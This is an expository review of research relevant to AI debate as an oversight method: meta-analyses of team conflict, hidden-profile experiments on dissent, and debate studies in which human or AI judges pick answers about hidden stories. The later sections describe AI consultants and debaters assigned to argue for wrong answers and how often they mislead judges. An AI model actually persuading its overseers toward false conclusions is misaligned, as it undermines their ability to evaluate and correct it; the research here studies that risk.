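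Fitting a quadratic curve can produce a false inverted U, because the curve cannot level off and stay level. If the data rise steeply and then flatten, the best-fitting quadratic has to bend down further along. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a study of 188 workers which concluded that moderate use of AI makes people most creative. On a seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the answers were between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% were between 6 and 7. The apparent decline in creativity among heavy users came from the steep rise among people who hardly used AI. When Simonsohn left out the lowest answers, the inverted U disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

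Simonsohn's alternative, published in 2018 as *Two Lines*, fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The test finds an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the invented example, the line through levels 3 to 5 still rises, so the test finds no inverted U. Choosing where to split the data is hard. Simonsohn's procedure, called Robin Hood, moves the split to strengthen whichever line has the weaker evidence. The first version of the test produced too many false positives, around 20%, in an example where the data were noisier on one side of the split. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

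Only some published curves pass such a test. Simonsohn and Leif Nelson describe an early version in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (2014). They contacted the researchers behind a study which had concluded that a sports team can have too many talented players, and the researchers proposed running the test on their own data. The second line fell significantly in basketball (p = .026) but not in soccer (p = .53). A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *questions about statistical claims in paper from recent nobel prize winners* (2025), criticizes the same research more harshly, attributing the downturn entirely to the quadratic curve.

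The problem is common in research on organisations. In *Thinking about U*, Haans, Pieters and He reviewed 110 articles on U-shaped relationships from one leading business strategy journal and found faults that included incorrect testing.

Nobody appears to have published a two-lines test of the curves that De Dreu, Farh and colleagues, and Shaw and colleagues reported. With the 71 project teams, the test would not be very sensitive. If 24 of them lay above the split, the decline would be significant only if conflict and creativity correlated at about −.40 or more strongly within that group. The declines may be real, but teams whose creativity rises with conflict and then levels off could produce the same published results. A designer who adds too much disagreement would waste some of the judge's time if the benefit only levels off, but would make the judge's decisions worse if the decline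 is real.

### Three meta-analyses

Most surveys of team conflict report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures move together, and do not test for a curve. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of zero means that half of the teams with above-average conflict also perform above average. A correlation of −.23 means that about 43% of them do, and one of −.09 means about 47%.

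De Dreu and Weingart pooled these correlations in 2003, as did de Wit, Greer and Jehn in 2012 and Yuan and colleagues in 2026.

| | 2003 | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with task conflict | 25 | 95 | 211 |
| Teams in those samples | 1,726 | 7,201 | 17,667 |
| Task conflict and performance | −.23 | −.01 | −.09 |
| Relationship conflict and performance | −.22 | −.16 | −.28 |
| Process conflict and performance | not included | −.15 | −.33 |
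| Status conflict and performance | not included | not included | −.38 |

The first of these results surprised researchers, who had expected task conflict to help, and the second partly supported their expectation. De Wit and his colleagues looked into why the results differed. When they restricted their analysis to the studies that existed in 2003, they got much the same pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the change came from newer studies. The first analysis included only five studies of decision-making teams, compared with 23 in the second.

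The difference between −.01 and −.09 is small, and part of it comes from a statistical correction. A team's average score is a noisy measure of its conflict, and noise pulls correlations toward zero, so analysts scale the raw correlation up to compensate. The raw average correlation in 2026 was −.06. Yuan and colleagues corrected it for disagreement between members of the same team, which gave −.09. Their *Online Appendix* reports −.07 with a correction based on the consistency of the questionnaire items, the kind de Wit used.

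The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 estimate, −.14 to −.04, shows how precisely we know the average relationship across all settings. It excludes zero, so the average is probably negative. The 80% credibility interval, −.48 to .30, shows how much the true relationship varies between settings, and it should contain the middle 80% of them. If the settings follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in about 38% of them. We can therefore infer rather little about any particular team from the average alone.

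The other kinds of conflict, process conflict and status conflict (a struggle over members' standing in the team), are more consistently harmful. For both, even the credibility interval lies entirely below zero, though the estimate for status conflict comes from only 15 samples and may change. Neither kind should often be a problem for the judge of an AI debate, because the rules set who speaks when and the debaters have no rank to defend.

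Teams that have one kind of conflict tend to have the others too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of disagreeing about the work. When de Wit statistically held relationship and process conflict constant, task conflict had a positive relationship with performance of .15, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to .29. De Wit advises caution because the correlations varied so much from study to study. Still, the result is some evidence that disagreement about the work is useful when the other kinds of conflict are absent, and an AI debate can come closer to that condition than most workplaces.

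### Conflict and the quality of decisions

These studies measure performance in many ways, including sales, course grades, inventions and a supervisor's general opinion. The quality of a team's decisions is the outcome closest to judging, and the 2026 estimate for that outcome is positive.

| What the studies measured | Samples | Correlation with task conflict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
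| Decision quality | 8 | .19 | −.29 to .67 |
| Financial performance | 8 | .12 | −.14 to .39 |
| Innovativeness | 35 | .05 | −.03 to .14 |
| Grades of student teams | 44 | −.02 | −.12 to .08 |
| Results of simulation exercises | 17 | −.04 | −.16 to .08 |
| General effectiveness | 99 | −.21 | −.28 to −.15 |

A correlation of .19 would mean that about 56% of teams with above-average task conflict make better decisions than average. But the estimate comes from eight samples with 528 teams in all, and its confidence interval means the true figure could be anything from 41% to 73%. The credibility interval for the correlation is wider still, from −.58 to .96, so task conflict could go with much worse decisions in some settings and much better ones in others. Yuan and colleagues warn that intervals based on so few samples are themselves unreliable.

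Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a clearly more negative relationship with general effectiveness than with decision quality, even after accounting for other features of the studies. De Wit had similarly found more favorable results for decision quality and financial performance than for overall performance. He suggests that the bad mood conflict creates may affect how people rate a team's overall performance. If so, some of the apparent harm to general effectiveness is harm to the team's reputation. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless caution against concluding that task conflict improves decisions, since its relationship with decision quality is not distinguishable from zero.

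These teams also differ from the official in the kind of question they face. Researchers classify a team's task as decision making when it requires reaching consensus on a problem that has no right answer, whereas the question about the flood barrier has one. Across 44 samples of teams with decision-making tasks, the correlation between task conflict and performance of all kinds was −.07.

### When task conflict does more harm

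Because the relationship varies so much, Yuan and colleagues looked for features of a study that go with better or worse results, and personal friction was one of the most important. Their model gives a correlation between task conflict and performance of about .07 in studies where task and relationship conflict were unrelated, and about −.25 in studies where the two types correlated at .8. Both earlier meta-analyses found the same pattern. One likely explanation is that people who already dislike each other hear an objection to their work as an attack and pay little attention to its content.

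The way researchers collected the data also made a difference.

| Feature of the study | Samples | Correlation of task conflict with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the members rated or measured performance | 168 | −.06 |
| Members rated their own team's performance | 43 | −.24 |
| Researchers measured performance after conflict | 76 | −.02 |
| Researchers measured both at the same time | 135 | −.13 |
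| Questions in Jehn's wording, about "conflicts" and disagreements | 180 | −.10 |
| Questions about debates and discussions | 14 | .17 |

When members rate their own team, those who have had a bad month are likely to say both that it argues too much and that it performs badly. This creates a correlation even if the arguments did no harm. The effect of self-rating held up when Yuan and colleagues tested the main features together.

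The wording of the questions is more relevant to AI debate. Behfar and colleagues published a scale in 2011 that asks about concrete behaviour such as debating, and teams that scored higher on it performed somewhat better. Task and relationship conflict correlate at about .55 with Jehn's questions but are almost unrelated with the newer ones. People asked about "conflict" seem to partly report how unpleasant their team is, even when the question is about the work. A judge reading a debate sees something closer to what the newer questions describe. But the evidence for the newer scale is thin. It comes from 14 samples, and the scale's advantage over Jehn's was no longer significant when Yuan and colleagues used uncorrected correlations or tested the main features together.

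The model's estimated correlation was also more negative for larger teams, at about −.05 for teams of three and −.19 for teams of ten. This may mean that disagreement among many people is harder to use, which would matter for a panel of ten AI critics. But team size had no separate effect in the joint test, so something else about the studies of larger teams may explain the difference. In any case, a new team member must be persuaded and coordinated with, whereas another AI critic only gives the judge more to read.

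Findings about which type of work suffers most from conflict have reversed over time. Jehn expected conflict to do most harm in routine work. De Dreu and Weingart found that it did more harm in complex work, de Wit found no reliable difference, and Yuan and colleagues found the worst results in production and service work (−.30), as Jehn had expected. For top management teams, de Wit reported a correlation of .09, compared with −.21 for other teams, but with more samples the figures became −.09 and −.13, which are not significantly different. National culture made no difference in the 2012 results, but in the 2026 results task conflict did less harm in more individualistic countries. Because these findings have changed so much, it would be unwise to build a debate protocol around any one of these conditions, apart from the repeated finding about personal friction.

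### Teams that already disagree a lot

The 2026 data also allow a rough check on the inverted U. If one such curve described all teams, more conflict should help in studies of teams that rarely argue, because they are still on the rising side, and hurt in studies of teams that argue constantly.

Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. Task conflict had a weaker negative relationship with performance in samples where the average level of conflict was higher. They then fitted a curve to this trend, with the following results on a five-point scale of conflict.

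| Average task conflict in the sample | Fitted correlation of task conflict with performance |
|---|---|
| about 1.5 | −.07 |
| about 2.1 | −.15 |
| about 2.6 | −.14 |
| about 3.2 | −.06 |
| about 3.8 | .13 |
| about 4.2 | .32 |

The correlation starts to rise once a sample's average passes 2.30 and is positive at the highest levels. The *Online Appendix* suggests that task conflict may become motivating only above a certain level. Yuan and colleagues also propose that teams used to disagreement have learned to work through it, while any dispute threatens a team used to harmony.

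This counts against the claim that too much conflict hurts but does not refute it, because the figures in the table come from a quadratic regression and Simonsohn's objection applies here too. Most samples have average conflict between about 2.1 and 3.2, and the fitted values for the samples with the most conflict depend heavily on the curve's shape at lower levels. The simpler finding, that the relationship becomes less negative as average conflict rises, does not depend on the curve. It held up in a check for whether a narrow range of answers in the lower-conflict samples had produced it, but it faded when Yuan and colleagues tested it together with the other features. In 2012, de Wit had found a weak trend in the opposite direction, with a more negative relationship in samples with more conflict on average (p = .096).

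Comparisons between whole studies are also hard to interpret. A study of design teams and a study of warehouse teams may differ in average conflict, but they differ in many other ways too, and each might have its own inverted U, peaking at a different level of conflict. De Wit warns that a pattern across studies need not hold across the teams within any one of them. At most, such comparisons make it look unlikely that one level of conflict, say 3 out of 5, is best for all teams.

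### How teams handle their disagreements

In a 2013 meta-analysis, DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty separated how much team members feel they differ from what they do about it. They concluded that the way a team works through its differences is at least as important as the amount of difference. Two teams could report the same level of conflict on a questionnaire, one because its members test each other's calculations and the other because its members defend their own and wait for the rest to give up.

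Arguments about the work seem less likely to become personal when members identify strongly with their team. In a survey of 88 development teams, *Swim or Sink Together*, by Schaeffner, Huettermann and colleagues, found that task and relationship conflict were less closely linked in such teams. Shared goals and team-based rewards did not weaken the link. Relationship conflict may do more damage the longer it lasts. In the 15 samples where researchers measured it more than once, its correlation with performance became more negative by about .07 with each measurement. The *Online Appendix* reports no such trend for task conflict.

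In AI debate, the designer can set many of these habits in advance. For example, a rule can require each debater to answer the other's last point or to support a claim with a verified quotation. Such rules affect how the debaters handle their disagreement without changing how much they disagree. Surveys of teams suggest that these rules deserve at least as much attention as the number of critics or rounds, although the surveys cannot show which rules would work.

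### Cause, and the outside judge

A correlation between conflict and poor performance does not show that conflict is the cause. A project that is going badly gives people more to argue about. Difficult work can also cause both arguments and failures, which can make helpful disagreement look harmful.

Suppose disagreement raises a team's chance of success by ten percentage points, whatever the project. On easy projects, quiet teams succeed 80% of the time and argumentative ones 90%. On hard projects, the figures are 30% and 40%. But hard projects cause more arguments, so 80 of 100 teams with hard projects are argumentative, compared with 20 of 100 with easy ones. Across all 200 teams, quiet teams succeed 70% of the time and argumentative teams only 50%. A survey that did not record difficulty would suggest that disagreement lowers the success rate by 20 points, when disagreement raises it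 by ten.

Some studies measure performance later than conflict, and the correlation in these studies is close to zero. Measuring in this order helps a little, because later results cannot cause earlier arguments. But the difficulty of the work could still affect both conflict and performance, since a project that is hard in March is usually still hard in June. Only an experiment in which researchers decide which groups include a dissenter can rule that out.

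Even a perfect causal study of teams would only partly answer the official's question. Task conflict correlates more strongly with how members feel about their team than with how the team performs. De Wit reports correlations of −.45 with trust, −.31 with commitment and −.24 with satisfaction. Losing trust may well make a team perform worse, but an outside judge should mostly avoid that harm. Team members can also answer an objection from their own knowledge, whereas the official has no training in hydrology. The same objection could be more useful to her, because she would never have thought of it, or more confusing, because she cannot tell whether it is sound.

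## Laboratory experiments on dissent in human groups

In laboratory experiments on dissent, researchers give every group the same problem and can choose one with a correct answer. In the most careful of these experiments, groups of three found the right answer more often when one member disagreed with the other two at the start. Groups in which all three members disagreed did no better than groups with a single dissenter. A dissenter who was right helped far more than one who was wrong.

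### Facts that nobody has put together

Most of these experiments use a hidden profile, a problem whose best option becomes clear only when the members of a group combine what they know. Suppose three engineers advise a council on whether to raise a flood barrier by half a metre. All three know the same two arguments for raising it, and each knows a different argument against. Any of them alone would recommend raising it. Together they have three arguments against and two in favour, but they will notice this only if they tell each other the arguments against.

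Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every member read the complete profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

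Discussion could have corrected the members' partial views, but two tendencies prevented this. Facts that everyone knows come up more often because more people can mention them. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support their own choice. In groups whose members all had facts favouring candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards.

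In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that a single member had brought, not on how much they discussed facts they all already knew.

Stasser and Titus expected conflict to help, because members who disagreed would have to explain themselves. They gave some groups facts that steered two members toward B and the other two toward C. Two of these 17 groups (12%) chose A, compared with five of the 21 groups (24%) in which everyone's facts favoured B, but the difference is not statistically significant. All seven successful groups happened to include at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

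This result is weak evidence against the value of dissent because the experiment barely tested it. Stasser and Titus controlled which facts people read, hoping to produce the intended preferences, but this often failed. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites a later calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the planned pattern of preferences.

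### One dissenter or three opinions

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by asking people for their preferences before forming the groups. The 447 students who took part had to choose one of four candidates, each with ten good or bad points, as a long-distance pilot for an airline.

| | Candidates A, B and D, each | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| What one member read | 4 good points, 2 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
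| What the three members knew together | 4 good points, 6 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

In trials with other students, 87% of those who read all the information chose C, but only 11% of those who read one member's share did. In the experiment, participants studied their share for 25 minutes, named a favourite and handed back the sheets. The experimenters then formed groups of three according to these favourites. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that its members had partly different information. Each group could talk for as long as it liked but had to decide unanimously.

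Earlier experiments had not separated the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was right. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. They made better decisions when all three members disagreed than when there was one dissenter, but when all three disagreed, one of them had to favor the best candidate. A later experiment used four candidates, so all three members could disagree and all be wrong.

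The 2006 experiment produced usable recordings of 135 groups. In 19 of them, every member had all the facts, and all 19 groups chose C. The other 116 groups faced the hidden profile.

| Favourites before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three members favour the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two favour one wrong candidate, the third favours another | 28% |
| Each favours a different wrong candidate | 25% |
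| Two favour the same wrong candidate, the third favours C | 65% |
| Two favour different wrong candidates, the third favours C | 59% |

Disagreement helped even when every member initially favoured a wrong candidate. Of the 46 groups whose members disagreed but included no supporter of C, the correct choice, 12 (26%) ended up choosing C. Only two of the 28 groups that began in agreement (7%) did so. Groups with one supporter of C chose C 62% of the time, compared with the third expected if each member's favourite had an equal chance of winning. The supporters of C had no better information than anyone else, so they must have won the others over in the discussion.

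The evidence is much stronger for the rise from 26% to 62% (p = .001) than for the rise from 7% to 26%. The smaller rise only just reaches significance in the test that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used (p = .044), and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about p = .065 for the same counts. The experimenters also could not randomly assign people to favour C. Those who favoured it after reading only three good points may have differed from the others in ways that also made them more useful in a discussion.

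Among groups that disagreed, the amount of disagreement made no visible difference. Groups with one dissenter chose C 44% of the time, and groups with three opinions chose it 43% of the time. These figures combine groups with and without a supporter of C. Performance rose with the first dissenter and then stayed level, which fits a threshold rather than an inverted U. But with so few groups, the true difference between one dissenter and three opinions could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. A group of three is also too small to show what happens when six advisers disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not test an even split between two camps, which Stasser and Titus had tried to create.

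The threshold may be higher for harder problems. In the professorship experiment, groups with three opinions chose the right candidate 50% of the time, groups with one dissenter did so 5% of the time, and groups that agreed never did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that because the best candidate's lead was smaller in this experiment, groups had to bring out more of the facts to see it, and one dissenter did not make them talk enough. But the groups with three opinions also always included a supporter of the right candidate, which could explain much of the gap.

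### What a dissenter changed in the discussion

Two assistants coded video recordings of the discussions to find out which facts people mentioned and how often.

| | All members agreed | One dissenter | Three opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the discussion | 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Share of the facts that members mentioned | 54% | 67% | 74% |
| Average repetitions of each fact mentioned | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

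Groups whose members already agreed had little reason to talk. In one such group, the members said whom they preferred, found that they had all chosen the same person, and finished without mentioning any facts.

Dissent also made the discussions less one-sided. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means members repeated two kinds of facts equally often. Groups that agreed favoured facts everyone knew over facts only one person knew, scoring 0.64, while groups with dissent scored 0.54. The scores for repeating facts that supported the speaker's favourite over facts that did not were 0.65 and 0.54. Dissent had much less effect on which facts people mentioned at all. That makes sense, because people can't tell whether a fact will be new to the others before they say it.

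Dissent led groups to talk more about C, and so did having a member who supported C. Groups that agreed mentioned 46% of the facts about C, groups with dissent but no supporter of C mentioned 58%, and groups with a supporter mentioned 77%. Once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues took into account how much each group had discussed C, dissent had almost no further effect on the decision. Longer and fuller discussion explained more of the benefit than less bias in which facts members repeated. But the researchers note that other experiments had lengthened discussions without improving decisions, and conclude that a group probably needs both fuller discussion and less bias. The evidence about discussion is correlational, because the experimenters chose who was in each group but did not control what members discussed. Groups may have said more about C because they were already coming to favor it.

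These figures also suggest why more disagreement stopped helping. A third opinion brought out another 7% of the facts, but C was so clearly the best candidate that the facts already discussed were probably enough. Similarly, in the flood debate, an opponent who quotes Annex F gives the judge most of the help an opponent can give, and a second opponent who quotes it again adds nothing.

A debate between two possible answers always includes someone arguing for the right one, so it most resembles the groups that succeeded 62% of the time. A critic that objects to an answer without knowing the correct one is more like a mistaken dissenter. The comparison has limits, because the students pooled facts they had memorised, whereas the official has none to contribute. She can gain a fuller account from the debaters, who have read the report, when they disagree.

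### Assigned and genuine dissent

The dissenters in the pilot experiment believed what they said. An organisation that wants dissent often has nobody who disagrees, so researchers have also studied assigning people to dissent. They have tested devil's advocacy, in which the critic argues against a plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a different plan. Cosier identifies this requirement as the fundamental difference between the two methods. AI critique and AI debate differ in much the same way.

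A typical experiment uses a business case. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people recommended strategies for a company after receiving an expert's proposal, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one, in writing or on video. Earlier studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had given conflicting results, but later summaries were more favourable. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that both techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also conclude that both work better than relying on experts without any conflict.

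In an experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), groups of fast-rising middle managers made better strategic decisions when they used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than when they sought consensus. The managers also reported reconsidering their assumptions more. But both techniques add structure to a meeting as well as dissent, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the structure might explain the improvement.

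Assigned dissent can also help groups solve hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more emotional conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to find. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, found that an advocacy procedure made groups discuss more facts, both those everyone knew and those only one person knew.

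Assigned dissent usually improves on having none, but Charlan Nemeth has argued that genuine dissent is better still. In a 2001 experiment, she and her colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and a sincere dissenter led to better results than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. An earlier experiment had suggested that people who hear a devil's advocate mainly think of more support for what they already believe.

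In one of those versions, the others knew that the advocate really held the assigned view, and the sincere dissenter still did better, so doubts about what the advocate believed cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people take an argument less seriously once they know someone asked for it. If so, AI debate has the same weakness whenever the judge knows that the rules assigned the sides. But the official needs to recognise a correct answer, which is a different skill from producing many good solutions.

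In a later experiment, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009, *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. They formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed about how to divide money between two options, and gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. The tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This suggests that assigned dissent may work best when it gets people to express differences they already have. It is less clear that these groups made better decisions, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

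### When disagreement becomes personal

*Preference-consistent evaluation of information* (2011) describes evidence that group members tend to keep their mistaken first choice even after discussing all the information, because facts that support it seem more important to them. Surveys of teams had suggested that disagreement about the work does more harm when there is also personal friction. De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers (2013) tested whether such friction makes people cling to their first choice in *Task conflict, information processing, and decision-making*.

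Each participant had to decide which of four people had caused a road accident. They read 19 facts that everyone in their group of three supposedly had, and three more that pointed to a man called Mr X. After they named a culprit, the other two members disagreed, one accusing a Mrs Y and the other a Mr Z, and between them revealed the six remaining facts. Together, the nine unshared facts showed that the culprit was Mr X's son. The other two members were fictitious, and the experimenters had prepared their replies in advance, so every participant met the same disagreement and received all the evidence.

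In the first experiment, 82 people watched the replies on video, rated the friction in the exchange (how personal and irritating it had felt), and then gave a final answer. For each additional point on the friction scale, the odds of staying with Mr X rather than finding the right answer were 3.6 times as high. People who felt more friction also used the others' facts less. This alone does not show that friction caused the stubbornness, since stubborn people may also be easier to irritate.

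The second experiment deliberately created the friction. Before the accident case, participants chatted by text with the same two fictitious people about which of four painters they liked best. These two shared the taste of half the participants and mocked that of the other half, suggesting among other things that only a poser would like that painter. Everyone then received the same calmly worded disagreement about the accident. De Wit's regression results imply the following final answers among the 94 people in the analysis.

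| Final answer | After a friendly chat | After a hostile chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mr X, the participant's first choice | 14 of 47 (30%) | 26 of 47 (55%) |
| Mr X's son, the right answer | 23 of 47 (49%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| Mrs Y or Mr Z, another member's choice | 10 of 47 (21%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |

The odds of staying with Mr X rather than finding the right answer were 3.3 times as high after a hostile chat as after a friendly one. When explaining their decision, participants in the hostile condition used an average of 1.0 of the six facts the others had revealed, compared with 1.6 in the friendly condition. They also reported making less effort to use all the information. Unlike people who felt more friction in the first experiment, they did not feel less able to cope with the disagreement.

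Much like a judge, these participants heard two other parties argue, could not question them and decided alone. The facts were the same in both conditions and the hostile remarks had nothing to do with the accident, yet the share of people who found the right answer fell from about half to little more than a quarter when the remarks were included. A debater that insults the official's intelligence could therefore make her less likely to correct a mistake, even if everything it says about the flood is true. An insult from a machine may hurt less than one from a person, and the experiments did not test whether it matters when debaters insult only each other. Every group also heard disagreement about the accident, so the experiments cannot show how much the disagreement itself helped.

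### An AI facilitator that took no side

If dissent helps mainly by bringing out facts, an assistant that simply asks people for their facts might work just as well. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. A city's score was its number of good facts minus its number of bad ones. The best city, Eldoron, scored 6, and the runner-up, Myloria, scored 2. But each member saw a selection of facts in which Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2.

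Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and some had an extra person as facilitator. In the rest, the facilitator was GPT-4o, a language model now well behind the strongest ones. It posted every 90 seconds, prompted quiet members to share their facts and kept a list of pros and cons. It had no facts of its own and did not argue for or against any city.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
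|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

The AI facilitator got people to share more. Groups with the facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without help. But their decisions did not improve. The differences in how often groups chose Eldoron could be due to chance, and the results make it unlikely that the AI facilitator raised the success rate by more than about six percentage points.

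The second row of the table shows where groups went wrong. Even without help, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to see that Eldoron was better, had they added up the good and bad points, but only about half as many chose it. The AI facilitator drew out more facts, but this hardly changed how many groups chose Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues also found that a point for or against Myloria affected a group's choice 86% more than a point for or against Eldoron. Members seem to have kept giving extra weight to Myloria, the city they had liked at first, much as de Wit's participants stuck with Mr X.

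Alsobay and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Sharing facts may have left too little time to weigh them, or the three additional facts may have been too few or the wrong ones. The researchers had also not asked the facilitator to recommend a city, because they wanted the decision to remain the group's own. As a result, nobody in any of the four conditions had the job of arguing against Myloria, and it is unknown whether such an opponent would have changed the decisions.

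## Debates before human judges who cannot see the evidence

In AI debate, a debater argues against each answer, and several experiments have tested whether this helps people settle a dispute about a story they have not read. In two studies that hid the story completely, judges chose the right answer about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Much of that advantage probably comes from seeing the best evidence for both answers, and less from the debaters' replies to each other.

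### A dispute about a story

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The later studies used only hard questions, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but all got right with unlimited time. The experimenters kept two answers to each question, the correct one and a wrong one that readers had found tempting.

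In one question, the judge must decide what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A debater arguing for the wrong answer can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. A judge who has not read the story then needs an opponent to quote another line, in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

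Debate and consultancy use the same questions, the same hidden story and about the same amount of text, so the main difference is that debate adds an opponent. The two debaters always take opposite sides and dispute the whole answer. But the opponent also searches the story for evidence, and not all of the experiments separate the effect of this second search from the effect of the arguing.

### Short arguments that did not help

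*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which 14 freelance writers argued for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could skim the story in that time, so the story was only partly hidden from them.

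On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68% of these right with the story alone, 73% when they also saw the quotations for both answers, and 72% when they saw the arguments too. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, so the arguments gave judges no benefit beyond that of the quotations. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

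The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so perhaps the judges needed to see replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment, again with the story open. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the opening statements and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not significant. The researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing does not seem to explain the result.

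These experiments are weaker evidence against debate than their titles suggest. Even the judges who saw no arguments had quotations chosen by writers on opposite sides and could look for more, so the experiments tested whether arguments help someone who already has evidence for both sides. Michael and colleagues also point out that the writers never had to reply more than once in defense of a claim, and that judges could not question them.

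### Human debaters against a lone consultant

In their 2023 study, Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge and let the judge decide when to end the debate. Nineteen people took turns as judges and debaters, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges rarely had an opinion at the start, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

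Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after questioning a human consultant. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the true advantage of debate could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points (p = .04). The researchers also began the consultancies four months after the first debates, when a somewhat different group of people was taking part. The difference was only just significant after they adjusted for each judge's skill.

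When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and as a consultant it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

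### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got a better result from AI debaters in 2024. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade. Their 21 human judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. Some judges only read a finished transcript, while others could question the debaters or the consultant after each round.

| | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
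|---|---|---|
| Judge had no help | not tested | 60% |
| Judge heard one consultant | 74% | 78% |
| Judge heard a debate | 84% | 88% |
| Estimate for people who have read the story | 92.5% | at least 89% |

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, whether or not they could ask questions. Surprisingly, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% without help. A lone consultant could mislead the model much more easily than it could mislead people, which makes the model's gain from debate look larger.

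Khan and colleagues also examined how debaters' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of AI debaters and rated them by who beat whom, as in chess. AI judges made more correct decisions when two copies of a highly rated debater faced each other, because extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. The better debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations.

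Results from human judges give some support to this trend. Judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used two weaker AI debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But accuracy was very similar with these two, even though AI judges had rated them far apart, so ratings from AI judges may not measure what persuades people. In the 2023 study, judges were also more accurate in debates with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% compared with 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% compared with 80%), though neither difference was significant.

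### What a judge loses without an opponent

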